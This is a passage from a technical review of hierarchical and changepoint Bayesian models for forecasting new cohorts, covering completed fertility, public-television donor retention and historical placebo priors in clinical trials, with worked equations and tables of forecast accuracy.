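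To test the model, Schmertmann and colleagues forecast completed fertility in 15 countries from data up to 1985. The mean absolute error was 0.15 children for women who were 20 in 1985, 0.09 at age 25, 0.03 at 30 and 0.01 at 35. The 90% intervals contained 92% of outcomes, compared with 73% without the model's penalty on age patterns. But the 92% includes women of 35 and 40, whose outcomes were nearly certain and always fell inside the intervals. Coverage was 85% at age 20 and 81% at 25. Most forecasts for women in their twenties were too low, because the model extended a recent decline too far. The worst forecast was for Portuguese women born in 1965, who had 1.83 children on average, while their 90% interval ran from 1.11 to 1.71.

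### A hierarchical model for each country

In 2020, Ellison, Dodd and Forster, in *Forecasting of cohort fertility under a hierarchical Bayesian approach*, kept the three historical patterns but let each country's own data determine how its rates change. If B(c, a) is the number of births to women of cohort c at age a, and W(c, a) is the number of women, the model is

B(c, a) ~ Poisson(W(c, a) × θ(c, a))

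log θ(c, a) = β₁X₁(a) + β₂X₂(a) + β₃X₃(a) + ε(c, a)

The X terms are the three principal components, this time of the logarithms of 653 complete schedules from women born between 1904 and 1953. Using logarithms prevents negative birth rates, which are possible in the earlier model. The coefficients β, which have very wide priors (normal, with a standard deviation of 30), are the same for all of a country's cohorts, so the components give one central schedule for the country. The error terms ε describe how each cohort departs from that schedule.

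From the sixth cohort onwards, the error at each age follows

ε(c, a) ~ N(q × ε(c−1, a) + r × [ε(c−1, a) + d], σ²)

where d is the slope of a line fitted to the last five errors at that age:

d = (1/30) Σₖ k × [ε(c−1, a) − ε(c−1−k, a)], with k running from 1 to 4

The weight q applies to staying at the latest value, and the weight r applies to continuing the recent trend. Both weights have half-normal priors with a scale of 0.5, and the standard deviation σ has a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.25. The first five cohorts have too few predecessors to give a slope, so they need simpler rules. In the first cohort the errors are independent, and in the next four each error depends only on the previous cohort's error at the same age.

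If q + r is less than 1, the errors shrink over time and the forecasts return to the central schedule. The equations alone do not determine where that schedule lies, since raising β and lowering every error to match would leave the birth rates unchanged. Ellison and colleagues require the errors in the latest calendar year to be uncorrelated with the three components. This makes the central schedule the best approximation to the latest year's rates that the components can produce.

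Suppose the birth rate at age 35 has been rising by 2% with each cohort and has just reached the central schedule. If the trend continued, the rate would be about 10% higher after five more cohorts. With invented weights of q = 0.15 and r = 0.83, the model forecasts a rise of 7%. With q = 0.10 and r = 0.70, it forecasts a rise of 3%, and the forecast rate has already started to fall by then.

Ellison and colleagues fit the model separately to each country, which takes about 15 minutes on average. The earlier model takes seconds because its posterior has an exact formula. The two models also differ in the information they use from other countries.

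| What the model needs | Schmertmann and colleagues | Ellison and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical age patterns | Older cohorts in many countries | Older cohorts in many countries |
| Balance between latest rate and trend | Older cohorts in many countries | The country's own recent cohorts |
| Size of unexpected changes | Older cohorts in many countries | The country's own recent cohorts |
| Level of fertility | The country's own recent cohorts | The country's own recent cohorts |

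The hierarchical model thus partially pools data mainly within each country. All ages and cohorts in a country share q, r and σ, so a young cohort's forecast depends on how rates have changed from one cohort to the next at every age.

### Forecasts from 2004 for 29 countries

Ellison and colleagues fitted both models and three simpler methods to the data available in 2004, then compared the forecasts with later outcomes. Myrskylä and colleagues' method extends the last five years' trend at each age for five more years and then holds the rates constant. Joop de Beer's method fits linked time series models across ages and cohorts. The simplest method keeps every rate at its latest value. The errors below are in children per woman.

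| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | 0.011 | 76% | 58% |
| Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.013 | 83% | 54% |
| Five-year extrapolation | 0.009 | 56% | 32% |
| De Beer's time series | 0.011 | – | – |
| Frozen rates | 0.020 | – | – |

The five-year extrapolation had the smallest error, but its intervals were far too narrow. In some countries its logarithmic score was too poor to fit on the chart. The hierarchical model's intervals were a little too wide in the middle and too narrow at the extremes, so it underestimated the chance of a large error.

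These errors are small partly because the test was fairly easy. Most countries had 12 outcomes, for women born from 1961 to 1972. These women were at least 32 in 2004 and had already had many of their children. The results don't show how accurate the forecasts are for women of 20 or 25, for whom borrowing should matter most. The outcomes are also far from independent, because they come from neighbouring cohorts and every forecast started in the same year.

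### Why the model struggled after communism

When Ellison and colleagues separated the post-communist countries from the rest, the two Bayesian models had opposite strengths.

| Countries | Model | Mean error | Coverage of 90% intervals | Coverage of 50% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-communist | Hierarchical | 0.78% | 71% | 54% |
| Post-communist | Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.45% | 96% | 75% |
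| Other | Hierarchical | 0.56% | 79% | 61% |
| Other | Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.85% | 77% | 44% |

Because birth rates had fallen sharply in the post-communist countries after the change of regime, the hierarchical model estimated a lower sum of q and r there, and its forecasts returned to the central schedule faster. This also made the intervals narrower, because a process that returns quickly stays close to the central schedule. In Russia, births at older ages kept rising after 2004, and the intervals did not cover the rise. The model gave more weight to the trend than to the latest rate, as it did in every country, but the fast return to the central schedule largely cancelled the trend.

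The earlier model did not have this problem because it set the size of its penalties from older cohorts in many countries, so a sudden break in one country could not change them. In the post-communist countries, the model's 90% intervals covered almost all the actual values, and its 50% intervals were clearly too wide. Elsewhere, these penalties gave less accurate forecasts than penalties set from the country's own data.

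Ellison and colleagues tried to combine the advantages of the two models by partially pooling q and r across countries. This raised the post-communist countries' estimates of q + r only very slightly, so it barely helped. Partial pooling has little effect on an estimate that a group's own data already make precise, and a country with a full record up to 2004 has about 600 observed rates from the sixth cohort onwards for estimating its two weights. The problem was that one pair of weights had to describe rates from both before and after the break.

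Ellison and colleagues suggest using a shorter run of data for such countries, adding expert opinion, or restoring the constraint on the shape of each cohort's schedule. With enough data from after the break, a changepoint could also separate the two periods.

### Twenty methods and the case for simple ones

Comparisons with simple extrapolation go back to Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018). In *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, they tested 20 methods, in 162 variants, on 1,096 birth cohorts from 29 countries. For each cohort, they hid the data after a chosen age between 20 and 39 and forecast the number of children by age 40. Only four methods consistently beat frozen rates. The table gives their errors as percentages of the true number of children.

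| Method | Median error | Mean error | 90% of errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year extrapolation | 0.8% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.9% | 2.7% | 7.1% |
| De Beer's time series | 1.0% | 2.9% | 8.3% |
| United Nations method | 1.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| Frozen rates | 1.6% | 3.3% | 8.7% |

The United Nations method, by Hana Ševčíková and colleagues, forecasts countries' total fertility rates with a hierarchical Bayesian model and then divides each forecast among the ages. Many of the 15 methods that ranked below frozen rates fit a mathematical curve to the age pattern without using trends over time or data from other countries. Bohk-Ewald and colleagues suggest that some complex extrapolation methods did badly because they overfitted past trends.

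The five-year extrapolation ranked best overall, but the two Bayesian methods had lower mean errors and fewer large misses. For women above 30, simple extrapolation was up to 40% more accurate than frozen rates. Below 25, it had little or no advantage and was often worse, while the United Nations method did particularly well. When a cohort has only a few years of births on record, its own trend predicts its later rates poorly, and other countries' experience is more useful. Above 35, the United Nations method had little advantage over frozen rates or did worse.

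Bohk-Ewald and colleagues repeated the comparison with United Nations data for 201 countries and again found that complex methods did not consistently outperform simple ones. None of the methods performed well when fertility changed abruptly. They made large errors for eastern Germany, where fertility collapsed after reunification, and for Algeria, where it fell from over eight children per woman in the 1970s to about two in the 2000s. Bohk-Ewald and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new method first show that it beats frozen rates and the two simple extrapolations.

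Ellison and colleagues accept that test but argue that a forecast also needs a realistic measure of uncertainty. The 2018 comparison partly supports them. Only eight of the 20 methods gave intervals, and six of those substantially underestimated the uncertainty. The other two were Schmertmann's model and a method whose intervals were much too wide. By their argument, a Bayesian model's better intervals justify the extra effort even when its central forecast is no more accurate.

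The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because simple extrapolation need not have poor intervals. A forecaster could run the five-year method on past data, record its errors for women of each age, and use the spread of those errors to set the intervals. The hierarchical model's own 90% intervals covered only 76% of outcomes, so a well-calibrated simple method might match it. Ellison and colleagues did not test one.

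### What happened to the forecast rebound

Schmertmann and colleagues also used the birth rates available in 2010 to forecast the fertility of women born up to 1990. They thought it highly likely that most countries would have slight rebounds as women born in the 1970s reached 45. The Human Fertility Database, a collection of birth records from mostly rich countries, now has outcomes for some cohorts born close to 1980. The table compares these outcomes with the forecasts. The ± figures are the standard deviations of the forecast change since the 1970 cohort.

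| Country | Born in 1970 | Forecast for those born in 1980 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.13 | 2.40 ± 0.07 | 2.20 (born in 1978) |
| Denmark | 1.98 | 2.16 ± 0.04 | 1.91 (born in 1979) |
| Sweden | 1.99 | 2.14 ± 0.04 | 1.92 (born in 1979) |
| Japan | 1.48 | 1.54 ± 0.05 | 1.48 (born in 1979) |
| Portugal | 1.68 | 1.49 ± 0.05 | 1.57 (born in 1979) |

Cohort fertility in the United States did rebound, but much less than forecast. Women born in 1978 had an average of 0.07 more children than those born in 1970, compared with about 0.22 more in the forecast if its increase was spread evenly over the ten cohorts. A brief from the Center for Retirement Research (2026) gives a similar average of 2.21 children for American women born from 1973 to 1977.

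In Denmark and Sweden, the model forecast a rise in fertility, but fertility fell. The outcomes were about 0.2 children below the forecast, or roughly five standard deviations, even though the women were already about 30 when the forecast was made. In the 1985 test, the mean absolute error at that age was only 0.03.

The main cause was a fall in birth rates that began around 2010 in many countries with relatively high fertility. According to Hellstrand and colleagues, the fall in the Nordic countries affected all ages from 15 to the mid-thirties, and postponement explained only part of it. The American data used for the forecast ended earlier, in 2007, when women born in 1980 were 27. Like the chain-ladder method for insurance claims, the model has no term for a shock that affects every cohort in the same calendar years. Its forecasts starting from 1985 extended a fall in fertility too far,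 and those starting from 2010 extended a rise too far.

For women born later in the 1980s, the gap looks larger. The forecasts from 2010 gave 2.01 children for Finnish women born in 1980 and 2.06 for those born in 1990. With data up to 2018, Hellstrand and colleagues expected fewer than 1.6 for Finnish women born in the late 1980s. They expected the Nordic average to fall from 2 children for women born in 1970 to about 1.8. These are also forecasts, and women might have more children at older ages than the methods assume. *Drivers and future of the fertility decline in the 2010s* allows for that with a new method based on possible patterns of catching up. This method gives the smallest declines in the study, but cohort fertility still falls in Finland, Norway and Iceland.

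Newer birth figures show no sign of a recovery. According to Nordic Statistics' *Record low fertility in the Nordics*, the region had 259,000 births in 2024, only 300 more than in the record low year of 2023. The Institute for Family Studies' *Fertility decline is broad based across education levels* reports that women in the United States born in 1990–94 had fewer children by age 30 than those born in 1975–79. The average fell from 1.72 to 1.42 among women without a college degree and from 0.84 to 0.58 among those with one. Later births could close the gap, but the Center for Retirement Research considers this unlikely because the gap is so large. NBER's *Declining Fertility in Wealthy Nations*, a 2025 digest of research by Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine, reaches a similar conclusion for recent cohorts in Canada, Japan and Norway as well.

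### Modelling first and later births separately

The models so far treat all births alike, although a woman with no children and a woman with two are unlikely to have the same chance of giving birth. Ellison, Bijak and Dodd, in *Can Incorporating Parity Information Improve the Reliability of Completed Cohort Fertility Projections?*, model births by parity, the number of children a woman already has. For each parity, the birth rate varies smoothly with age and cohort. The model assumes that all women in a cohort are childless at age 15, then uses the births at each age to update how many have no children, one, two or at least three.

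This model borrows different information from other countries, namely how quickly completed fertility usually changes. It takes the age patterns from the country's own data. In the pooled data used for forecasts from 2015, the change from one cohort to the next had a standard deviation of about 0.05 children. The model uses that figure as the standard deviation of each step in a random walk, so the standard deviation ten cohorts ahead would be about 0.16 without other information. It uses similar random walks for the shares of women at each parity who go on to have another child.

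Ellison, Bijak and Dodd tested the model on 16 countries with forecasts from 2000, 2005, 2010 and 2015, although not every country had enough data for all four years. They also fitted a version that ignores parity. Lower CRPS values are better.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage of 90% intervals | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity model | 0.012 | 87% | 0.013 |
| Same approach without parity | 0.013 | 94% | 0.015 |
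| Five-year extrapolation | 0.015 | – | 0.015 |
| United Nations method | 0.019 | 70% | 0.022 |
| Schmertmann and colleagues | 0.026 | 71% | 0.022 |
| Frozen rates | 0.028 | – | 0.028 |

The new model had the best average score and nearly correct coverage. A version without parity achieved most of the improvement over the older Bayesian methods, so the smooth surfaces and the limit on changes between cohorts probably mattered more than parity. The five-year extrapolation still beat the parity model in many individual countries and years. The comparison leaves out the 2020 hierarchical model. Schmertmann's model did little better than frozen rates this time, partly because it overestimated the recovery in the Netherlands from 2000 and in the United States from 2005.

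The good coverage applies only to the total number of children. For birth rates at single ages, the parity model's 90% intervals contained 60% of outcomes. If women have children later than forecast, the forecast rates are too high at younger ages and too low at older ones, and much of the error cancels in the total. The intervals for single ages are therefore too narrow for planning that depends on when births happen, such as providing maternity care.

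Forecasts from 2000 for Czechia show how much the choice of method can matter for young women. The parity model and its simpler version predicted a return to about two children per woman, while the other methods predicted a steep fall to unprecedented levels. Fertility declined gradually, which was closer to the parity model's forecast. In 2000, women born in 1975 were 25 and their birth rate seemed to have peaked, but it was not yet clear from the data how soon it would fall. By 2005 the methods largely agreed.

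When methods disagree this much, a forecaster can combine them. In *Synergy in fertility forecasting*, Shang and Booth averaged six models for 17 countries, weighting each model by its past accuracy at each forecast horizon. Separate weights for each horizon suit cohort fertility because, in the 20-method comparison, simple extrapolation did best for women over 30 and the United Nations method did best for those under 25.

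## Donor cohorts: when newer donors behave differently

After a sudden change such as the end of communism, older cohorts can be a poor guide to new ones, but forecasters often don't know whether or when a change has happened. A changepoint model estimates this from the data, so that forecasts for a new cohort can draw only on cohorts that joined after the change. Gopalakrishnan, Bradlow and Fader (2017), in *A Cross-Cohort Changepoint Model for Customer-Base Analysis*, tested such a model on donors to a US public television broadcaster, which raises much of its budget through appeals during special programmes.

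The data cover a random third of the people who first gave between 1990 and 2000, grouped into 11 yearly cohorts with 56,423 donors in total. For each later year, the records show whether each donor gave at least once. The main test used models fitted to data up to the end of 2002 to forecast how many donors in each cohort would give in each year from 2003 to 2006.

### Hidden dropout and yearly giving

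Donors rarely announce that they have stopped giving, so someone who has not given for two years may have left for good or may give again next year. To account for this, Fader, Hardie and Shang (2010), in *Customer-Base Analysis in a Discrete-Time Noncontractual Setting*, assign each donor a hidden probability of leaving permanently at the start of any year and a hidden probability of giving in a year if still active.

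Suppose a donor gives in the first and third of the five years after joining, and in no other year. The donor must have been active until the third year, but there are three explanations for the two empty years that follow. If the yearly probability of leaving is 20% and an active donor gives with probability 50%, their relative weights are

- left before the fourth year: 0.2
- skipped the fourth year, then left: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08
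- still active, but skipped both years: (0.8 × 0.5)² = 0.16

The probability that the donor is still active in the fifth year is therefore 0.16 / 0.44, or 36%. The order of the earlier gifts makes no difference, so the model needs only the number of gifts and the year of the last one. Over n years there are n(n + 1)/2 + 1 possible combinations of the two. For six years, this reduces 64 possible giving histories to 22.

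Gopalakrishnan and colleagues extend this model. Each donor has a dropout score a and a giving score b, and the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ turns them into probabilities:

P(leaves this year) = Φ(a)

P(gives this year, if still active) = Φ(b)

Within a cohort, the dropout and giving scores follow a joint normal distribution with five parameters: the mean and variance of each score, and the correlation between the two. The model also adjusts for household income, household size and distance from the broadcaster, but these have little effect on the forecasts.

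### Why a cohort needs three years of data

Suppose 40% of a cohort gives again in the first year after joining. Perhaps nobody has left, and each donor gives with probability 40% every year. Or perhaps 60% of the remaining donors leave each year, and those who stay always give. Both explanations fit the first year equally well, but the first implies that 40% of the cohort will give in the fifth year, while the second implies about 1%.

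Estimating five parameters requires at least five independent facts about the cohort. These come from the shares of donors with each combination of gift count and year of last gift. Since the shares add up to 100%, n repeat years provide n(n + 1)/2 independent ones, which is one after the first year, three after the second and six after the third. A cohort therefore needs at least three repeat years. Recruiting more donors would make the estimates of these shares more precise but wouldn't add new shares.

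The 2000 cohort had only two repeat years by the end of 2002, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues left it out of the fit. A hierarchical model could in principle include it and use the older cohorts to make up for its limited data. However, in an early version of the study with the same title, *A Cross-Cohort Changepoint Model for Customer-Base Analysis*, Gopalakrishnan (2011) warns that the estimates for such cohorts may not converge and may also distort the common distribution. Because the cohort was left out, its forecast ignores two years of giving that the broadcaster had already seen. The test therefore shows how well the models forecast a cohort with no data, not how well they forecast later giving from a cohort's first few years.

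### Separate breaks for separate parameters

A classical changepoint model divides the cohorts into regimes, each with its own distribution, and makes all five parameters change at the same point. If only one parameter has really changed, the model loses data from the older cohorts that would help estimate the other four.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues instead let each parameter have its own breaks. Suppose there are ten cohorts, the mean dropout score changes at the sixth, the mean giving score changes at the ninth, and nothing else changes. The model then predicts a new cohort's mean dropout score from the last five cohorts, its mean giving score from the last two, and everything else from all ten. Cohorts within a regime still differ, and the model partially pools them.

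The number of breaks is unknown, and each extra break adds another mean and variance to the model. Standard sampling methods assume a fixed number of parameters, so Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use a reversible-jump sampler, which can move between models of different sizes. In each round, and for each of the five parameters, the sampler

1. proposes to add a break, remove one or keep the current number;
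2. splits a regime at a random cohort if it is adding a break, merges two neighbouring regimes if it is removing one, and sometimes moves the existing breaks if the number stays the same;
3. draws new means and variances for the affected regimes, based on the cohorts now in them;
4. accepts or rejects the proposal, depending on how well it explains the cohorts compared with the current arrangement, with a correction if the move is easier to propose than its reverse.

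The posterior probability of a given number of breaks is the share of rounds with that number. Forecasts average over the rounds, so when a break is uncertain, the forecast combines predictions with and without it.

The model always assigns a new cohort to the latest regime, whereas the earlier changepoint example for the society gave each new cohort a 10% chance of starting a new regime. Because the model does not allow for another break, its intervals for future cohorts are likely to be too narrow.

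### Forecasts for the 2000 cohort

The table compares the errors for 2003 to 2006. The middle column shows the average error for the ten cohorts used in fitting. The trend models describe differences between cohorts with a smooth curve and extend that curve to the next cohort.

| Model | Error, 1990–1999 cohorts | Error, 2000 cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend across cohorts | 12% | 39.8% |
| Smooth trend, with calendar-time effects | 13% | 39.2% |
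| Ordinary partial pooling | 11% | 38.1% |
| One set of breaks shared by all parameters | 11% | 39.2% |
| Separate breaks | 11% | 22.6% |
| Separate breaks, with calendar-time effects | 11% | 15.2% |

The model with shared breaks showed little evidence of any break, so its forecasts were almost the same as those from ordinary partial pooling. Allowing separate breaks reduced the error for the 2000 cohort by about two fifths. Adding calendar-time effects, which change all donors' dropout and giving scores in a particular year, reduced the error further.

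The older cohorts' errors hardly changed because their forecasts borrowed little information from other cohorts. Each had thousands of donors and between three and twelve repeat years, so the shrinkage weight on its own data was close to 1. For the 2000 cohort that weight was zero, and the forecast came entirely from the distribution the model assigned to it.

It is less clear how much of the improvement is due to the breaks, because Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did not test ordinary partial pooling with calendar-time effects. If donors in all cohorts became more likely to leave in the late 1990s, this could appear as a difference between cohorts in a model without those effects, because the newer cohorts gave only in those years. Calendar-time effects barely helped the trend model, which suggests that they are not enough by themselves. But the trend model lets only two of the five parameters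 differ between cohorts, so it is a poor substitute for the untested model.

The error measure also penalizes uncertainty, even in a forecast centred on the outcome. For each posterior draw, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues simulate the number of donors giving in each year, calculate the percentage error, and then average over years and draws. A forecast centred exactly on the outcome, with a standard deviation of 19%, would have an average error of about 15%. A forecaster could therefore improve the expected score by reporting a single value instead of a distribution, which is not possible with a proper score such as the CRPS. The study also doesn't report coverage, so its results don't show whether any of the models was calibrated.

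As a further check, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues left out both the 1999 and 2000 cohorts. The full model's errors were 19.0% for the 1999 cohort and 12.9% for the 2000 cohort. The forecast for the 2000 cohort improved slightly even though the model had less data, so differences of two or three points between models could easily be luck. The forecasts for the two cohorts also cover the same four test years, so they are not independent tests.

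### What changed with the 1996 cohort

The full model gave a 73% probability to at least one break in the correlation between dropout and giving scores, most likely at the 1996 cohort. Before the break, the average correlation was about −0.20, so donors who were likely to stay also tended to give more often. From 1996 on, it was about 0.01. The other four parameters showed no strong evidence of a break.

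An invented example shows why the correlation matters. Suppose half of a cohort's donors have a 10% chance of leaving each year and the other half have a 40% chance. Suppose also that half of all the donors give in 70% of their active years and the other half in 30%. The table compares the share of the cohort that gives when the loyal donors are the frequent givers with the share when loyalty and frequency are unrelated.

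| | First year | Fifth year |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal donors give more often | 41% | 22% |
| Loyalty and frequency unrelated | 38% | 17% |

In the first case, the donors who remain are mostly frequent givers, so giving declines more slowly. A forecaster who assumed this pattern for a cohort without it would expect too many gifts, and the error would grow over the years. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues estimate a much smaller shift than the one in this example.

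The evidence for the break is weaker than 73% may suggest. The model gave every number of breaks from zero to nine the same prior probability. After fitting, the probability was 27% for no break and at most 73% for one break, so the data favoured one break over none by less than three to one.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues suggest that the Telecommunications Act of 1996 may have contributed by giving viewers more channels. Public television's prime-time audience fell from 2.3% of US households in 1990 to 1.4% in 2006. But the researchers did not test this explanation, and a gradual loss of viewers would not necessarily produce a sudden break between cohorts.

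The model also estimates that dropout rose over calendar time in every cohort. It can separate this rise from differences between cohorts only because it assumes that a donor's scores do not change with years since the first gift. If donors tend to tire of giving the longer they have been donors, the model will attribute some of that effect to calendar time.

### How large a shift must be to be detected

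Gopalakrishnan and colleagues simulated sequences of ten cohorts to test which breaks the model could detect. One parameter shifted at either the sixth or the ninth cohort, and the other four stayed the same. Detection depended on the size of the shift relative to the standard deviation between cohorts within a regime. When this ratio was above about 4, the model detected the break with high probability, even with only two cohorts after it. When the ratio was below 3, the model often missed the break. It rarely detected false breaks, giving more than 90% probability to a single regime for the parameters that had not changed.

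The renewal rates of the society's cohorts vary with a standard deviation of about 4 points, so a ratio of 4 means a fall from 60% to 44%. A fall of 8 points would often go undetected, but it would more than double the forecaster's typical error if the model kept forecasting new cohorts from the old average. The typical error for a new cohort's true rate would be √(8² + 4²), or 8.9 points, compared with 4 if the forecaster knew the new average.

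These simulations treated each cohort's parameters as known, which makes detection easier than in practice. A more realistic simulation generated individual donors, using parameters similar to those estimated from the real data and shifting the correlation from −0.25 to 0 at the seventh of 11 cohorts. The model gave a 93% probability to exactly one break in the correlation. Its error for the held-out eleventh cohort was 9.0%, which is roughly what to expect when all the model's assumptions are correct. Its error for the real 2000 cohort was higher, at 15.2%.

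### The delay before a break shows

Even a large shift takes years to detect, because a cohort needs three repeat years before it can enter the model. The first cohort after a break in 1996 could not enter until the end of 1999. By the end of 2002, only four post-break cohorts had entered.

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues also ran the full model as if the data had ended in each year from 1995 onwards. Each time, they held out the next cohort and forecast the following four years.

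| Data up to | Held-out cohort | Error, held-out cohort | Average error, fitted cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1993 | 22.6% | 13% |
| 1996 | 1994 | 22.5% | 16% |
| 1997 | 1995 | 22.3% | 12% |
| 1998 | 1996 | 21.8% | 14% |
| 1999 | 1997 | 24.7% | 10% |
| 2000 | 1998 | 26.2% | 20% |
| 2001 | 1999 | 31.1% | 36% |
| 2002 | 2000 | 15.2% | 11% |

With data up to 1998 or 1999, the model assigned almost no probability to a break. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues say that the held-out forecasts got worse at these two dates, as expected if new donors had changed before the model could detect it. The errors only partly support this explanation. They rose for the 1997 and 1998 cohorts, but the error for the 1996 cohort, the first after the supposed break, was slightly lower than for the three cohorts before it.

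The probability of a break at 1996 rose once the data reached 2001, but the forecasts became much worse, even for cohorts with many years of data. In many cohorts, at least as many donors gave in 2002 as in 2001. The donor model treats dropout as permanent, so the low giving in 2001 raised its estimate of how many people had left, and its forecasts for later years were too low. A model that allowed donors to lapse and return might have forecast better. The calendar-time trend may have added to the error, because a curve fitted up to an unusually low final year can slope too steeply downwards.

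The original analysis ended in 2001. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues added the data for 2002 after seeing these poor forecasts, and they openly describe how this led them to the cause. But the result for the 2000 cohort therefore comes from an end date chosen after another had failed. Its error of 15.2% is also by far the lowest of the eight, and the other seven average 24.5%. A broadcaster making forecasts at the end of 2001 could not have known that giving would recover the following year.

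The rolling test covers only the full model, so it doesn't show whether separate breaks would have beaten ordinary partial pooling at any date other than 2002.

### An earlier model and a different break

The 2011 version of the study compares the two approaches at several dates, apparently using the same broadcaster's donors. Its model has a single break, shared by all parameters, and no calendar-time effects. It places the break at the 1998 cohort rather than 1996. It also finds a different change: newer donors were more likely to drop out, and their likelihood of dropping out varied more from donor to donor.

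The two versions differ partly because their models make different assumptions. The 2011 model assumes that dropout and giving are unrelated within a cohort, so it could not have shown a change in their correlation. A rise in dropout among all donors could also have appeared in its results as a change between cohorts. The finding that newer donors differed in some way is therefore more secure than either version's account of when or how they changed.

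The next table shows forecasts of how many members of the 2000 cohort would give in the year after each cut-off. The typical error is the root mean squared error over all the simulated forecasts, so it includes their spread.

| Data up to | Actual | Mean forecast, one break | Mean forecast, ordinary pooling | Typical error, one break | Typical error, ordinary pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2,625 | 3,197 | 3,563 | 1,357 | 1,182 |
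| 2001 | 2,201 | 2,218 | 2,808 | 1,183 | 923 |
| 2002 | 1,822 | 1,728 | 2,247 | 1,018 | 798 |
| 2003 | 1,551 | 1,590 | 1,594 | 77 | 77 |

At the first three dates, the changepoint model's mean forecast was closer to the outcome, but its typical error was larger. Only a few cohorts had joined since the break, so the model was very uncertain about the new regime. Gopalakrishnan argues that a manager should prefer the forecast with the more accurate mean. That is reasonable for a single best guess, but anyone who needs a range must also know whether the wider distribution is calibrated, and one cohort is not enough to tell. The results also don't clearly rule out ordinary pooling, since the actual numbers fell between the 9th and 27th percentiles of its forecasts, which is low but not extraordinary.

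In 2003 the fit included the cohort's own three years of repeat donations, and the typical error fell from around 1,000 to 77 under both models, so the choice between them made almost no difference.

### Other models for new customers

Later work has mostly developed different models instead of repeating this test on other organisations' donors. *Bayesian Nonparametric Customer Base Analysis with Model-Based Visualizations* (Dew and Ansari, 2018) studied purchases in two mobile games. In its model, a customer's probability of buying depends on curves for calendar time, time since the last purchase, time since the first purchase and number of past purchases. The curves have Gaussian process priors, under which nearby points on a curve are likely to have similar values. The model forecast spending better than established alternatives, including some that assume customers eventually stop buying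 for good.

Unlike the donor model, this model allows behaviour to change with time since the first purchase. But all customers share the same curves and differ only in their general level of spending, so the model cannot represent a break between cohorts. Far beyond the observed dates, the calendar curve also returns to a simple shape the analyst chose in advance.

Orduz models the retention of customer cohorts with Bayesian regression trees, which combine many small decision trees based on a cohort's age, its position in time and the month. In the published test, which uses only synthetic data, most outcomes fell inside the 94% intervals, including for a cohort with just four months of data in the fit. Orduz notes that the model assumes fairly stable behaviour across cohorts and suggests regime switching as future work.

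A changepoint model can forecast the total for a new cohort, but its forecasts for individual new donors differ only slightly, according to income, household size and distance. *Overcoming the Cold Start Problem of CRM* (Padilla and Ascarza, 2021) addresses how to tell new customers apart when a company has seen only their first purchase.

In the largest recent test, *Forecasting Revenue with its Customer-Base Drivers*, Kim, McCarthy and Lee (2026) used weekly card transactions from 966 US companies, far more organisations than the donor study covered. They trained a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to forecast the number of new customers, repeat orders per customer and average order value. Its average error for total sales was 30% lower than that of the best established customer-base model they tested, but only 2.65% lower than that of a Transformer trained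 to forecast total sales directly. The 2.65% difference could be due to chance.

Every model in that test was less accurate for companies with highly volatile customer bases, and the new model's advantage over other flexible methods narrowed. Kim and colleagues recommend wider uncertainty ranges and more frequent updates for such companies. Their data end in February 2020, so the test does not measure any model's accuracy during the pandemic.

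## Clinical trials: small control groups and historical patients

A randomised trial compares patients given a new treatment with a control group, often given a placebo. Earlier trials of other drugs for the same disease usually had placebo groups too. A hierarchical model can treat those groups as the older cohorts and the new trial's placebo group as the newest. If the earlier groups predict the new one well, the investigators can give fewer patients a placebo and finish the trial sooner.

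In these trials, the investigators chose to make the newest cohort small. Its size is therefore no reason to expect it to behave differently from earlier cohorts, whereas the size of the society's 2025 cohort, with 25 members, was. The risk is that patients, hospitals or other treatments have changed since the earlier trials.

### Eight earlier placebo groups

The drug company Novartis borrowed in this way when it tested secukinumab for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. Patients counted as responders if they improved by 20% on a standard set of criteria after six weeks. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) lists the placebo results of eight earlier trials.

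| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo patients | 107 | 44 | 51 | 39 | 139 | 20 | 78 | 35 |
| Responders | 23 | 12 | 19 | 9 | 39 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Response rate | 21% | 27% | 37% | 23% | 28% | 30% | 12% | 29% |

A meta-analytic-predictive (MAP) prior is a hierarchical model's forecast for a new cohort, made before that cohort has any data and used as its prior. Here, the analyst fits the two-level model to the log odds of response in the eight groups and simulates the response rate of a ninth. The MAP prior includes the variation between trials, whereas using the old posterior unchanged as the prior would pool the trials completely. Updating the MAP prior with the new patients' results gives the same answer as fitting one hierarchical model to all nine groups.

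*Getting started with RBesT (binary)* (Weber, 2026) reports a refit with a posterior median of 0.36 for τ on the log-odds scale and a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.90. The resulting prior for a new group has a mean of 25.5% and a 95% interval from 10.6% to 46.1%. Complete pooling of the 513 patients would give an interval of only about 21% to 29%. The prior for τ matters less here than it did with the society's four cohorts. When Weber halved the scale of the half-normal prior for τ from 1 to 0.5, the interval for a new group narrowed only to 12.9–44.2%.

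The investigators used a simpler prior, Beta(11, 32), which has a mean of 25.6% and is somewhat narrower than Weber's. They then assigned four patients to secukinumab for every one on placebo.

### How many patients the prior is worth

The effective sample size of a prior is the number of patients whose data would provide the same information. For a beta prior, it is usually measured as the sum of the two parameters. Beta(11, 32) is therefore equivalent to data from 43 patients, 11 of whom responded, although it is based on 513 patients.

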